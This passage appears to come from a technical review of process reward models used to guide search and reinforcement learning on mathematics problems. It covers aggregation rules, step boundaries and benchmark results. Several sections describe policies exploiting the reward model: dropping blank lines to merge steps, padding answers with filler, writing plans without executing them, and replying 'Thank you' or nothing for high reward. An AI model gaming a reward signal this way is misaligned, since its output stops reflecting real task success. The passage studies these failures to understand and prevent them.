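| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

At width 1, the search selects nothing, so the two scorers give almost the same results. At width 4, the PRM adds 3.4 to 8.9 points, while perplexity adds nothing for Qwen and lowers the scores of Llama and Mistral by 5.4 and 3.9 points. The standard errors range from 1.0 to 3.7 points, so the dip for Mistral at width 3 may be due to chance.

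The margins between candidates were often tiny. In 44.3% of 2,770 selections by perplexity on biology questions, the two best scores differed by less than 0.1. In one such selection, the search rejected the right line of reasoning by 0.009.

The experiments support the claim that a better scorer lets search use more candidates. They don't confirm the predicted turning point for PRMs, because reaching it would have taken too much computation. Width 4 already took about a week on one GPU for each subject and random seed. Dalal and colleagues also didn't measure Δ and σ, so they fitted the formula to the results afterward. The losses with perplexity could reflect a systematic preference for predictable text as easily as random noise.

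Two suggested checks are to compare beam widths 1 and 2 on a small set of problems and to see how close the top scores are. The width comparison would catch a scorer as poor as perplexity, but it could miss a PRM with rare but severe errors, which may do well at width 2 and badly at width 256.

### Backtracking when the scores are slightly wrong

Beam search cannot return to a partial solution it has deleted. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study what a search gains by being able to go back. They consider verifiers that predict success and whose scores are off by at most a factor of 1 + ε.

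Small verifier errors add up when a search never backtracks. In one example, the policy writes strings of *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*. The verifier multiplies the correct score by 1 + ε for every valid string ending in *a*. With correct scores, a sampler that picks letters in proportion to policy probability times score would choose *a* and *b* equally often. With ε = 0.1, it chooses *a* 52.4% of the time. Over 400 letters, that makes about 210 *a*'s instead of 200, a shift of nearly one standard deviation. The shift grows in proportion to the string's length, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length, so the bias is more visible in longer strings.

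The VGB algorithm can delete its latest step. At each point, the probability of moving back is proportional to the current score, and the probability of moving forward to each possible next step is proportional to the policy's probability of that step times its score. If the verifier's score for the current position is too high, the continuations will tend to score lower by comparison, and the algorithm is likely to move back.

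The strongest guarantee assumes that every intermediate score is within the factor 1 + ε and that the algorithm can check finished solutions exactly. The output then comes as close as desired to the ideal distribution, in which better solutions are proportionally more likely. For solutions of H steps, the number of moves in a single run grows roughly with H² × (1 + ε)⁴.

This covers small errors much better than it covers exploitation. If a PRM gives 0.95 to a step whose true chance of success is 0.01, it is off by a factor of 95, and 95⁴ is about 81 million. The exact final check is also unavailable in ordinary use, because nobody knows the answer in advance.

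A second theorem drops the final check and needs the errors to be small just on average over good solutions. In return, it guarantees only that the algorithm will not make typical good solutions drastically less likely than they should be. A small average error over the policy's ordinary samples does not ensure that search will succeed. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case where that average is tiny but no algorithm can succeed, because the errors are concentrated in the rare region that contains the good solutions.

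Beam search can fail even with perfect predictions. In another of their examples, a solution is a string of 20 binary digits. A string that starts with 1 gets a reward of about 0.002, whatever follows. A string that starts with 0 gets a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. Because the policy continues at random, strings that start with 0 average only about 0.001. A beam search that keeps up to 512 strings therefore drops all of them and ends with a reward of 0.002. Sampling strings in proportion to their reward gets at least 1/3 on average. This failure isn't exploitation, because the scores contain no errors. Beam search fails because the scores measure the policy's average reward from each point rather than the reward of the best continuation.

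The experiments cover bracket matching, short Python tests and artificial tasks. VGB generally matched the desired distribution better than forward-only sampling, but in most cases it used more compute. Rohatgi and colleagues did not test VGB with a mathematical PRM or compare it with beam search on mathematics.

### A guarantee for beam search and its price

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for a search that prunes without a PRM. The search ranks partial solutions by the policy's probability for the text, estimated from samples, and uses a reward model only on finished solutions. The pruning score is the sum of token log-probabilities, so it ranks candidates exactly as a running product of the probabilities would.

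Sampling can overestimate the probability of rare tokens. If a token has a true probability of one in a million but appears once in 100 samples, its estimated probability is 1%. Many such tokens together can crowd the right one out of the beam. In some cases, ordinary beam search loses the right solution at least half the time if it draws at most C²/16 samples per partial solution, where C is 1 divided by the probability of the right next token. If that probability is 1%, C²/16 is 625 samples.

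He and colleagues propose dropping every token whose estimated frequency is below a threshold. For a fixed solution length and target accuracy, the number of samples needed then grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C². The theoretical threshold depends on the probability of the right token, which is unknown in practice, so they also offer a version based on the most frequent token.

The guarantee assumes that the right partial solution is more probable than every alternative of the same length, by a fixed margin per token. This condition is strong because it implies that the right next token is always the most probable one, so a program with the exact probabilities would find the right solution without any search. He and colleagues construct a case that violates the condition, in which a beam of one loses the right solution at least three times in four, however many samples it draws.

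Better search also leaves the reward model's errors in place. The bound on the total loss includes the term

2 × √(C̄ × ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error and C̄ is 1 divided by the policy's probability of writing the whole right solution. More samples or beams do not reduce it. In the longest simulation, with 40 steps and an average probability of about 0.8 for each right step, C̄ is about 7,500. With ε² = 0.01, the term comes to about 17, although the largest possible loss is 1. The guarantee therefore covers the loss of good solutions during pruning, but it gives no useful protection against a reward model that picks the wrong finished solution.

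### The missing comparison of pruning rules

None of these studies varied the pruning rule while keeping the PRM, policy and budget fixed. Snell and colleagues went up to 256 beams but pruned only by the newest score. Liu and colleagues reached the same budget and compared three rules, but only for scoring finished solutions. Dalal and colleagues used the newest score with at most 16 candidates per round.

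Comparing results across papers doesn't fill the gap. *From Correctness to Utility* and *Linking Process to Outcome* use nearly the same set-up, with budgets of 4, 8, 20 and 100 and policies from the same two model families. But *From Correctness to Utility* applies the running minimum to an ordinary PRM, while *Linking Process to Outcome* tests a differently trained reward model, so any difference in accuracy could come from the reward model.

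The argument for using a running minimum or product to limit exploitation in large beam searches therefore relies on best-of-N results and on arithmetic that also supports the opposite conclusion.

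## Cutting at newlines: what splitting, merging and padding do to the total

Every aggregation rule combines a list of step scores, and moving the step boundaries changes that list. Most published systems split a solution at newlines or blank lines. The policy generates those line breaks, so a search that ranks solutions by their totals can select for layout as well as reasoning.

### The delimiter in training and in search

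Snell and colleagues cut each answer into steps at every newline. To get one step per line, they put four worked answers from PRM800K in the policy's prompt, each with its steps on separate lines. They used the same prompt to generate the PRM's training data and to run the search, so the PRM scored text laid out much like its training data.

Zhang and colleagues split solutions into steps at blank lines, which are stored as two newline characters in a row. Their training solutions came from several Qwen mathematics models. They applied the training loss only to the last token of each step, so the PRM was trained to score only at the end of a paragraph. Liu and colleagues also split at blank lines when they searched with this PRM and others.

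If training and search use different delimiters, the number of steps changes. Suppose a solution has four paragraphs of three lines each. Cutting at blank lines gives 4 steps. Cutting at every newline gives 15, because the 12 lines each become a step and the three blank lines become empty steps. If every step scores 0.97, the product is 0.89 with 4 steps and 0.63 with 15.

The scores may also become less reliable when steps are cut differently than in the PRM's training data. A PRM trained on paragraphs would have to score single lines, at positions where it wasn't trained to produce a score, while one trained on single lines would have to give three lines a single score. Neither mismatch causes an error message, because the PRM returns a number at any position the program reads.

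In a related case, Snell and colleagues found that their PRM worked less well on the output of a second model, which they had fine-tuned from the same base to revise its own earlier answers. They attribute this to differences between that model's text and the PRM's training data. But the revised answers differed in more than layout, so the harm from changing only the delimiter remains unknown.

The same delimiter can produce steps that contain different amounts of reasoning for different policies. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, the Llama policy's prompt specified the response format, while the Qwen policies' prompt was only a short request to reason step by step. The search split both kinds of output at blank lines.

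A policy may also write no blank lines at all. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens per step in their searches, which is enough for many complete solutions. If a solution that short has no blank lines, beam search treats it as one step and cannot use PRM scores to prune it halfway.

### A policy that stopped writing blank lines

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, using a PRM trained on PRM800K and splitting responses into steps at blank lines. One version of their training formula penalized responses with more steps, even when the total reward was the same. The policy learned to leave out blank lines, which made each response a single very long step.

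In their published example, the problem is to find the length of the median from Q in a triangle PQR with PQ = QR = 34 and PR = 32. The response chooses coordinates that put a right angle at Q and make QR 32 units long, so it gets √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30. Its later calculations follow correctly from the wrong coordinates. With no blank lines, the response counts as one step, so the wrong coordinates and the valid calculations share one score. The minimum, product, last-step score and mean all equal that score, and the PRM gives the whole response a single score, as an ORM would.

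The cause was a flaw in the training formula, and Cheng and colleagues avoided it with a formula that does not depend on the number of steps. Search cannot train a fixed policy to drop its blank lines, but it can select unusual layouts that the policy sometimes produces.

Suppose a policy makes the same mistake in 16 samples. When it writes the faulty step on one line, the PRM gives that step 0.30. One time in ten, the policy spreads the step over three lines, and each line scores 0.67. The chance that at least one of the 16 samples uses three lines is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If one unlucky score gives the only correct solution a minimum of 0.60, best-of-N ranking by minimum step score picks the three-line version of the mistake whenever it occurs.

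Layout affects the ranking here because it varies between candidates. If the policy split every step of every solution into three equal pieces, each minimum would become its cube root and the ranking would stay the same. The differences would shrink, though. Minimums of 0.30 and 0.90 would become 0.67 and 0.97, so less noise could reverse their order.

### Three changes of layout under four rules

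The table uses invented scores to show three changes. Splitting divides a wrong step into three, merging joins a wrong step to the correct step before it, and padding adds ten filler steps at the end.

| Change | Step scores before | Step scores after | Minimum | Product | Last step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 0.98, 0.95, 0.30, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.97 | 0.30 → 0.67 | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.82 |
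| Merging | 0.98, 0.95, 0.20, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.60, 0.97 | 0.20 → 0.60 | 0.18 → 0.57 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.78 → 0.85 |
| Padding | 0.98, 0.95, 0.30, 0.97 | the same four, then ten at 0.98 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.93 |

Splitting, merging and padding all raise the mean. Splitting and merging can also raise the minimum, but padding cannot. Only merging can raise the product. Under the last-step rule, splitting and merging have no effect if they leave the final step alone, but padding replaces the only score the rule uses.

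These results depend on how the PRM reacts to a new boundary, and the assumption differs for each change.

**Splitting.** The example assumes that the PRM gives the three pieces equal scores that multiply to the original 0.30. Each score is the chance that one piece is right, given everything before it. With n equally scored pieces, the lowest score is 0.30 to the power 1/n, which is 0.55 for two pieces, 0.79 for five and 0.89 for ten.

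A PRM that locates the error precisely might score the pieces 0.99, 0.30 and 0.99 instead. The minimum would then stay at 0.30, and the product would hardly change.

A PRM that predicts success should still give about 0.30 at the end of the third piece, because the solution then contains the same words as it did at the end of the original step. The split only adds two earlier scores. If those are 0.80 and 0.50, the minimum stays at 0.30 and the product falls from 0.27 to 0.11.

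More generally, suppose a PRM's score depends only on the words so far and not on where the previous step ended. Adding a boundary then adds one score and leaves the others unchanged, so it cannot raise the minimum or the product, and removing a boundary cannot lower them. With such a PRM, search under either rule favors solutions with few boundaries. Splitting can raise the minimum only if the PRM scores the latest step separately from the rest, as a PRM with correctness labels is meant to do.

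**Merging.** The merged step gets 0.60 only if its right half can make up for its wrong half. A strict judge would give it at most 0.20, because the probability that two claims are both right cannot exceed that of the less likely claim.

Real PRMs may be more lenient with long steps. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps from existing solutions, either by repeating text or by having a language model reword them at greater length. The meaning and correctness stayed the same, but the PRM consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. Length may not be the only cause, because the published plot compares original steps with reworded ones, and rewording can also make an argument easier to follow. They also didn't join a wrong step to a right one, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect in the merging example but not its size.

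Judges can also be biased against long steps. In *LUCID*, GPT-5-mini graded steps from PRM800K, and its pass rate was 7 to 10 percentage points below the human rate on steps of up to 200 characters and about 30 points below it on longer ones. Murugaboopathy and colleagues point out that long steps tend to come late in a solution, where this judge is harsher, so length explains only part of the difference. With a judge like this, merging steps could easily lower the total.

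Padding a solution with extra steps at the end can never raise the minimum or the product. The other entries assume that the PRM scores filler steps highly even after an error. In the filler transcript from Snell and colleagues, closing phrases scored highly but the final blank steps did not.

Padding can also lower a right solution's score, because each added step scored below 1 shrinks the product. Ten filler steps scored 0.98 each reduce any product by 18%, so the score of the right solution to Maya's problem would fall from 0.80 to 0.65.

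Filler lowers the product only when it forms its own steps. If the PRM scores long steps higher, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a policy can put the extra words inside a step instead. Suppose a wordier version of the wrong step scores 0.40 instead of 0.30. The minimum rises to 0.40 and the product from 0.27 to 0.36, with the same number of steps.

### What happens when training adds up the scores

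Reinforcement learning usually adds up step rewards, and a sum is even easier to inflate than a mean. The ten fillers in the table would raise the sum from 3.20 to 13.00. Cheng and colleagues compared a sum with a close approximation to the minimum when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM scores. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. They explain that the PRM gave high scores to steps that plan a solution, so the policy learned to write plans without carrying them out. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3. Exploitation still began at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, because the policy had learned to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing at all. A response made up of a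 single filler step with a high score gets a high total under all four aggregation rules.

In a blog post about the same project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they rejected the product, the obvious alternative to the minimum, because it approaches zero when a solution has many steps and cannot handle the negative scores that their PRM sometimes gives. (Two scores of −0.5, for example, multiply to +0.25.) *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, also attributes the sum's failure to a few high-scoring steps making up for wrong ones.

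### More boundaries, more rounds of selection

Step boundaries affect only the totals in best-of-N, but in beam search they also determine how often the search prunes. The budget is measured in beams, not rounds, so a search with 256 beams has the same budget whether its solutions have 5 steps or 15, although the PRM gives three times as many scores for 15 steps.

Each additional round is another chance to lose a good candidate. In the earlier noise example, with a quality gap of 2σ and a quarter of the candidates kept per round, the search loses the right one 77% of the time over 15 rounds and 39% of the time over 5. These figures assume the same quality gap in every round. If the extra boundaries cut the same argument into smaller pieces, neighboring candidates will probably differ less, which makes each choice harder.

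When the verifier is accurate, frequent checks greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* illustrates this with a monkey that types at random. If a perfect verifier checks each letter separately, a three-letter word takes 26 × 3 = 78 attempts on average. If it checks only complete words, the average is 26³ = 17,576. When the verifier is unreliable, more frequent checks also mean more errors that can misdirect the search.

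The experiments in that paper vary the number of rounds without moving the step boundaries. The method, VG-Search, checks the candidates only every g steps. After each check, the policy extends each surviving candidate by g − 1 steps without a check, then writes several versions of the next step. With g = 1 this is ordinary beam search, which ran for up to 12 rounds, while g = 3 gave 4 rounds.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy and a Skywork PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. The adaptive version uses the g that performed best on 250 separate problems.

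| Samples | Check after every step | Adaptive interval | Best-of-N | Compute saved by the adaptive version over beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.0 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 49% |
| 128 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49% |
| 256 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 41% |

The adaptive version does better at every budget, but at 128 samples it solves only about four more problems. It uses a different interval for each difficulty level, so some of the gain may come from matching the search to the problem.

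The best frequency of checks depended on the policy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had no special training in mathematics, did best on MATH-500 with a check after every step. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did best with a check after every second step, and checking only every fourth step hurt it. A weak policy needs more correction, even from an imperfect PRM, because it is less able than a strong one to write several correct steps unaided.

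The paper also suggests that splitting at blank lines makes the steps too short. With one 8-billion-parameter PRM, more than half of the score changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the score range. Many checks therefore gave the search almost no new information, and some may have scored an unfinished thought. That would help explain why a longer interval between checks can improve accuracy as well as save compute, but the experiments do not separate this effect from the benefit of exploring more varied solutions.

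*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a later theoretical paper, proves that, under its assumptions, finer checking works better once compute passes a threshold. In the VG-Search experiments, by contrast, larger budgets generally favored less frequent checks. The theory assumes that finer verification is more accurate, which may not hold if a newline cuts a thought in half. The two papers mostly agree that harder problems need finer checks, although on the AIME competition problems, the hardest in the VG-Search tests, less frequent checks tended to do better at medium and high budgets.

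### Beams at different points in the argument

Beam search compares candidates that have the same number of steps, but some may have made more progress than others. Suppose Maya's problem has four parts: the cost of the pens, the cost of the notebooks, the total and the change. Candidate A writes one part per line and candidate B writes two per line. After two rounds, A has correctly worked out both costs and B has reached the correct final answer.

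How A and B rank depends on what the PRM measures. If the policy gets each remaining part right 80% of the time, a perfect predictor of success gives A a score of 0.8² = 0.64 and B a score of 1. A PRM that judges correctness might instead give 0.95 to a step with one part and 0.95² ≈ 0.90 to a step with two.

| Candidate after two rounds | Parts finished | Predicted success | Correctness, newest step | Correctness, running product |
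|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one part per line | 2 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B, two parts per line | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The predictor scores B higher because B is further along, while the judge of correctness scores the other candidate higher because it contains fewer claims. The predictor's ranking is accurate here, since B is more likely to end with the right answer. The risk is that a candidate reaches a wrong answer quickly and the PRM misses the error, as with the very short solutions that Snell and colleagues saw.

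When the reward model scores steps for correctness, search can instead favor candidates that delay the calculation. Suppose a third candidate spends its first two steps restating the problem and scores 0.98 for each. Its running product is 0.96, so it outranks both A and B without having calculated anything. If the search keeps choosing such steps, it may run out of rounds before it reaches an answer.

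Choosing among four continuations of the same partial solution raises the same difficulty. The policy may end one continuation after a short line and write half a page in another before the next delimiter. Placing step boundaries according to the model's confidence instead of at newlines could make steps more comparable, but only if confidence tracks progress in the argument.

### Two PRMs trained on steps of different lengths

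Searches guided by RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B used nearly twice as many tokens as those guided by RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B. The two PRMs' training solutions also differed in step length.

| Training data | RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step | 46.6 | 58.4 | 1.25 |
| Tokens per solution | 236.9 | 333.1 | 1.41 |
| Steps per solution, from the two averages | 5.1 | 5.7 | 1.12 |

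Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer training solutions may have given the Deepseek version a preference for length. The training data differ in length by a factor of only 1.41, however, so the search would have to amplify the difference by a further factor of about 1.4. Repeated selection could do this if the PRM favors slightly longer steps in every round.

Best-of-N selects only once, among finished solutions, and its results suggest that some of the effect occurs without repeated selection. Zheng and colleagues tested it on MATH-500 with 16 samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using the minimum step score to rank solutions. A Qwen2.5-Math PRM selected solutions that were on average 30% longer than those a Math-Shepherd PRM selected, and its accuracy was slightly lower (45.0% against 46.4%).

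The RLHFlow comparison does not isolate step length as the cause. The two sets of training data came from different policies, so they probably also differ in their errors, wording and difficulty. A cleaner test would cut the same solutions into longer and shorter steps, train one PRM on each version, and run both with the same policy.

The two searches used the same number of beams but different amounts of computation, so a difference in accuracy between them could come from the extra text as well as the quality of the scores. More text did not always improve accuracy. In another comparison by Liu and colleagues, searches with a Qwen2.5-Math PRM used more tokens than searches with Skywork-PRM-7B but reached nearly the same accuracy.

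## Boundaries chosen by a model

Line breaks often don't match the decisions in an argument, and a policy can add or remove line breaks without changing its reasoning. Several research teams therefore use a model to place the step boundaries. How well this resists exploitation depends on whether the policy can influence where that model places them.

### Who controls the boundary

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that takes a solution and returns a list of text pieces with a score for each. Under this definition, the segmentation rule is part of the PRM, and an ORM is a PRM that leaves the solution in one piece. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) groups segmentation rules by technique: step markers that a policy learns to write, cuts based on the model's confidence, and simple rules for newlines or punctuation. Grouping them by what controls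 the boundary is more useful for studying exploitation.

Some rules place step boundaries using the probabilities that the policy assigns to possible next tokens. A program splits the text where these probabilities indicate that the policy is uncertain, so the policy controls the boundaries indirectly.

A policy can also mark its own step boundaries. The simplest way is to prompt it to number its steps. *StepWiser* (2025) uses examples to train the policy to divide its reasoning into coherent chunks, with no loss in accuracy. A second model, the judge, reasons about each chunk before judging it. The judge's training labels come from comparing how often completions succeed when they start just before the chunk and just after it.

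Other boundaries are outside the policy's control. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) runs beam search over fixed-length blocks of tokens and scores them with a value model, which predicts success much as a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels does. The researchers tune the block size on separate problems. They avoid scoring every token because it takes more compute and because an imperfect value model's errors may compound.

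| Arrangement | What sets a boundary | How the policy could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Doubt about the next token | By becoming more or less certain |
| Declared segments | A marker that the policy writes | By writing the marker somewhere else |
| Fixed blocks | A token count | By adding words, which shifts later text into other blocks |
| A separate segmenting model | That model's reading of the text | By changing the wording |

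Fixed blocks also give all unfinished candidates in a beam search the same number of tokens after each round, so none can gain an advantage by putting more text into each step. A concise candidate can still be further along in the argument than a wordy one.

### How AdaptiveStep finds its steps

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, cut solutions at the tokens the policy was least sure of. They build the PRM's training data as follows:

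1. The policy writes 30 solutions to each training problem, and a program removes duplicates.
2. The program records the probability that the policy gave to each token it wrote.
3. It sets a threshold so that 2% of all tokens fall below it.
4. Each token below the threshold ends a step, and the end of the solution is always a scoring point too.
5. The policy completes the solution eight times from each boundary, which gives the step a hard Monte Carlo label, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

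Liu, Lu and colleagues use the minimum step score for best-of-N, as *Math-Shepherd* did. They base the 2% figure on a claim about how much of human thinking is deep thinking, which is a weak reason for choosing it in a language model.

A 2% threshold gives one boundary per 50 tokens on average, which is close to the average step lengths of 47 and 58 tokens in the training data of the two RLHFlow PRMs. But the boundaries are unevenly spaced, since a low-confidence passage may contain several and a high-confidence one may continue for many tokens without any.

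In solutions from a Mistral-based policy, only 2.7% of the cuts fell on newlines, while 29% fell on conjunctions and 21% on mathematical formulas, although formulas made up less than 4% of the tokens. Cuts fell on about one in nine formula tokens, compared with one in fifty tokens overall.

Guided decoding applies the same threshold while the policy generates text. The policy normally picks the most probable next token. If that token's probability is below the threshold, the PRM instead scores several of the most probable tokens, each added to the text so far, and the policy continues with the highest-scoring one.

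Placing step boundaries where the policy is uncertain means the PRM compares candidates where they are likely to differ. If the policy gives one token a probability of 0.99, four samples will all contain that token 96% of the time, and scoring them separately is almost useless. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, all four samples agree only 12.5% of the time.

The two uses of the threshold differ slightly. The training data have a boundary wherever the policy sampled an improbable token, while guided decoding checks the probability of the most likely token. Suppose the policy gives the right digit a probability of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05. If it samples the wrong digit, the training data may have a boundary there, whereas guided decoding takes the right digit without consulting the PRM.

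### AdaptiveStep against PRMs that score at newlines

Liu, Lu and colleagues trained one PRM from Llama-3.1-8B and another from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They compared both with two public PRMs that score at line breaks, Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM. The policies were Mistral and Llama models tuned on MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems. The tests were MATH-500 and the GSM8K test set, which has 1,319 grade-school word problems.

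In best-of-N, the Llama-based AdaptiveStep PRM did best on GSM8K with both the Mistral and Llama policies, but on MATH-500 only with the Mistral policy. The next table shows accuracy in guided decoding. Its column headings use the base models that the paper gives for the same PRMs in another test.

| Test set | Policy | No PRM | Math-Shepherd (Mistral) | AdaptiveStep (Mistral) | ER-PRM (Llama) | AdaptiveStep (Llama) |
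|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 77.1 | 75.7 | 77.3 | 75.1 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| MATH-500 | Mistral | 25.0 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 28.6 |
| MATH-500 | Llama | 38.8 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 38.6 | 42.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.4% on MATH-500 is a relative increase, from 25.0% to 28.6%, or 18 more problems solved out of 500. Among PRMs with a Llama base, AdaptiveStep leads by 0.8 to 4.4 points. Among PRMs with a Mistral base, it leads by 0.8 and 1.7 points on GSM8K and is roughly level on MATH-500.

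Guided decoding favors AdaptiveStep because it requires scores in the middle of sentences, whereas Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM were trained to score only at the ends of lines. The result shows that a PRM works better at positions like those it was trained on, but a step-by-step beam search would use Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM at the line ends they were trained on.

A better way to test the boundaries themselves is to keep each PRM fixed and change where the program reads its scores. Liu, Lu and colleagues did this using best-of-64 with the Mistral policy, evidently on GSM8K.

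| PRM | Base model | Scores at its usual boundaries | Scores at five random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep | Llama | 90.45 | 90.22 |
| ER-PRM | Llama | 88.70 | 87.71 |
| AdaptiveStep | Mistral | 85.82 | 86.96 |
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral | 86.50 | 86.20 |

Reading the scores at random positions changes accuracy by at most 1.1 points, or 15 problems, and it improves the Mistral-based AdaptiveStep PRM's accuracy. On the Llama base, AdaptiveStep's lead over ER-PRM grows from 1.8 points to 2.5 when both are read at random positions. The lead must therefore come mainly from how the PRMs were trained rather than from where the program reads the scores.

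The PRMs' training differs in more than step boundaries. AdaptiveStep's data come from a single policy, with eight completions per step. ER-PRM's data have fewer solutions than AdaptiveStep's but 16 completions per step, and Math-Shepherd's data come from several models. The two public PRMs were also trained on problems from the MATH test set, though not those in MATH-500, which puts AdaptiveStep at a disadvantage on MATH-500.

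Some of these differences have larger effects than the scoring positions. Switching AdaptiveStep's base model from Mistral to Llama adds 4.6 points in the table above. In another test, Liu, Lu and colleagues kept the Mistral base and the cutting rule but trained on solutions from the Llama policy, and best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K fell from 85.8 to 83.4.

The comparison did not include a PRM trained on the same solutions split at newlines, so the value of splitting by model confidence in training remains unknown. The closest test used programming problems, where an ORM trained on the same data held up less well than the AdaptiveStep PRM as N grew. This shows a benefit from scoring steps, but newline steps might have provided it too.

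### Entropy cuts with the same base models

Another measure of doubt is entropy, which uses the whole set of next-token probabilities. If the policy gives token v a probability P_v, the entropy is

H = −Σ P_v log P_v.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places a step boundary wherever the entropy H exceeds 1.0, which corresponds to about 2.7 equally likely tokens. With natural logarithms, H is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely, so an even choice between two tokens is not enough for a boundary.

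At each boundary, the policy continues with each of the two most probable tokens, then takes the most probable token at every position until the next boundary. This produces a tree of solutions, and each piece gets a Monte Carlo label from the final answers below it. Cao and colleagues exclude brackets and similar symbols, where high entropy may have little to do with the reasoning. The tree branches most often at words such as "then", "if", "thus" and "so".

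They rebuilt the Math-Shepherd PRM and OmegaPRM from the same data and base models as their own PRM. OmegaPRM uses tree search with rule-based steps. They also trained a version of their own PRM in which the policy samples text between boundaries instead of always taking the most probable token. Each PRM chose among solutions from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The table shows how accuracy changed from best-of-2 to best-of-64 on 675 problems from OlympiadBench and 5,000 from MATH.

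| PRM | OlympiadBench, 7B | OlympiadBench, 72B | MATH, 7B | MATH, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, rebuilt | 16.9 → 13.9 | 18.8 → 24.7 | 43.8 → 46.2 | 47.0 → 60.4 |
| OmegaPRM, rebuilt | 14.5 → 16.9 | 18.7 → 24.4 | 43.4 → 47.6 | 48.0 → 61.4 |
| Entropy cuts, sampled text | 17.5 → 19.1 | 18.8 → 24.1 | 44.0 → 50.1 | 46.9 → 60.3 |
| Entropy cuts, most probable text | 16.0 → 19.4 | 19.4 → 30.2 | 44.0 → 50.6 | 48.9 → 64.7 |

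The smaller rebuilt Math-Shepherd PRM loses 3 points on OlympiadBench as the number of samples grows, which looks like exploitation. The loss is only 20 answers out of 675, but the decline is fairly steady. Newline boundaries alone don't explain it, because the public Math-Shepherd PRM rises from 15.9 to 18.8 on the same test, and the larger rebuilt version also rises.

With 7 billion parameters, both versions with entropy cuts do better than the rebuilt newline PRMs. With 72 billion, entropy cuts on sampled text do no better than Math-Shepherd, and only the version with the most probable text beats it. Most of the larger PRM's advantage therefore seems to come from how the policy generated the training solutions, and entropy boundaries seem to help it only when those solutions are the most probable text.

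### Entropy peaks and keywords in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy, so damage from bad boundaries can accumulate over many updates. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) cuts each response at its five highest entropy peaks, dropping any peak within ten tokens of one already kept, so even a long response has at most six segments. Each token receives its segment's PRM score, normalized and combined with a reward for the final answer.

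They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three ways of cutting and tested it on MATH-500.

| Boundaries in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five random positions | 2.4% |
| Equal lengths | 29.8% |
| Entropy peaks | 64.4% |
| No PRM, reward for the final answer only | 61.2% |

Ding, Lv and colleagues suggest that random and equal cuts mix right and wrong reasoning in one segment, so a high score also rewards the wrong part and a low score also penalizes the right part. This is plausible, but the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much better the boundaries are. The untrained model reached 49.8% with four worked examples in its prompt, so 2.4% means that training collapsed. A run with entropy cuts and a different way of normalizing the scores also collapsed, after its sixth epoch, although the paper lists its accuracy as 64.0%.

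In AdaptiveStep, random step positions changed best-of-64 accuracy by about a point, a much smaller effect than in the training result. Search uses the scores once and doesn't update the policy, so the training result is poor evidence that entropy cuts would produce large gains in search.

Cutting at entropy peaks also isn't essential for stable training. In the same experiments, the minimum-based method of Cheng and colleagues, which originally split responses at blank lines, reached 64.2%, one problem fewer than the 64.4% for entropy peaks.

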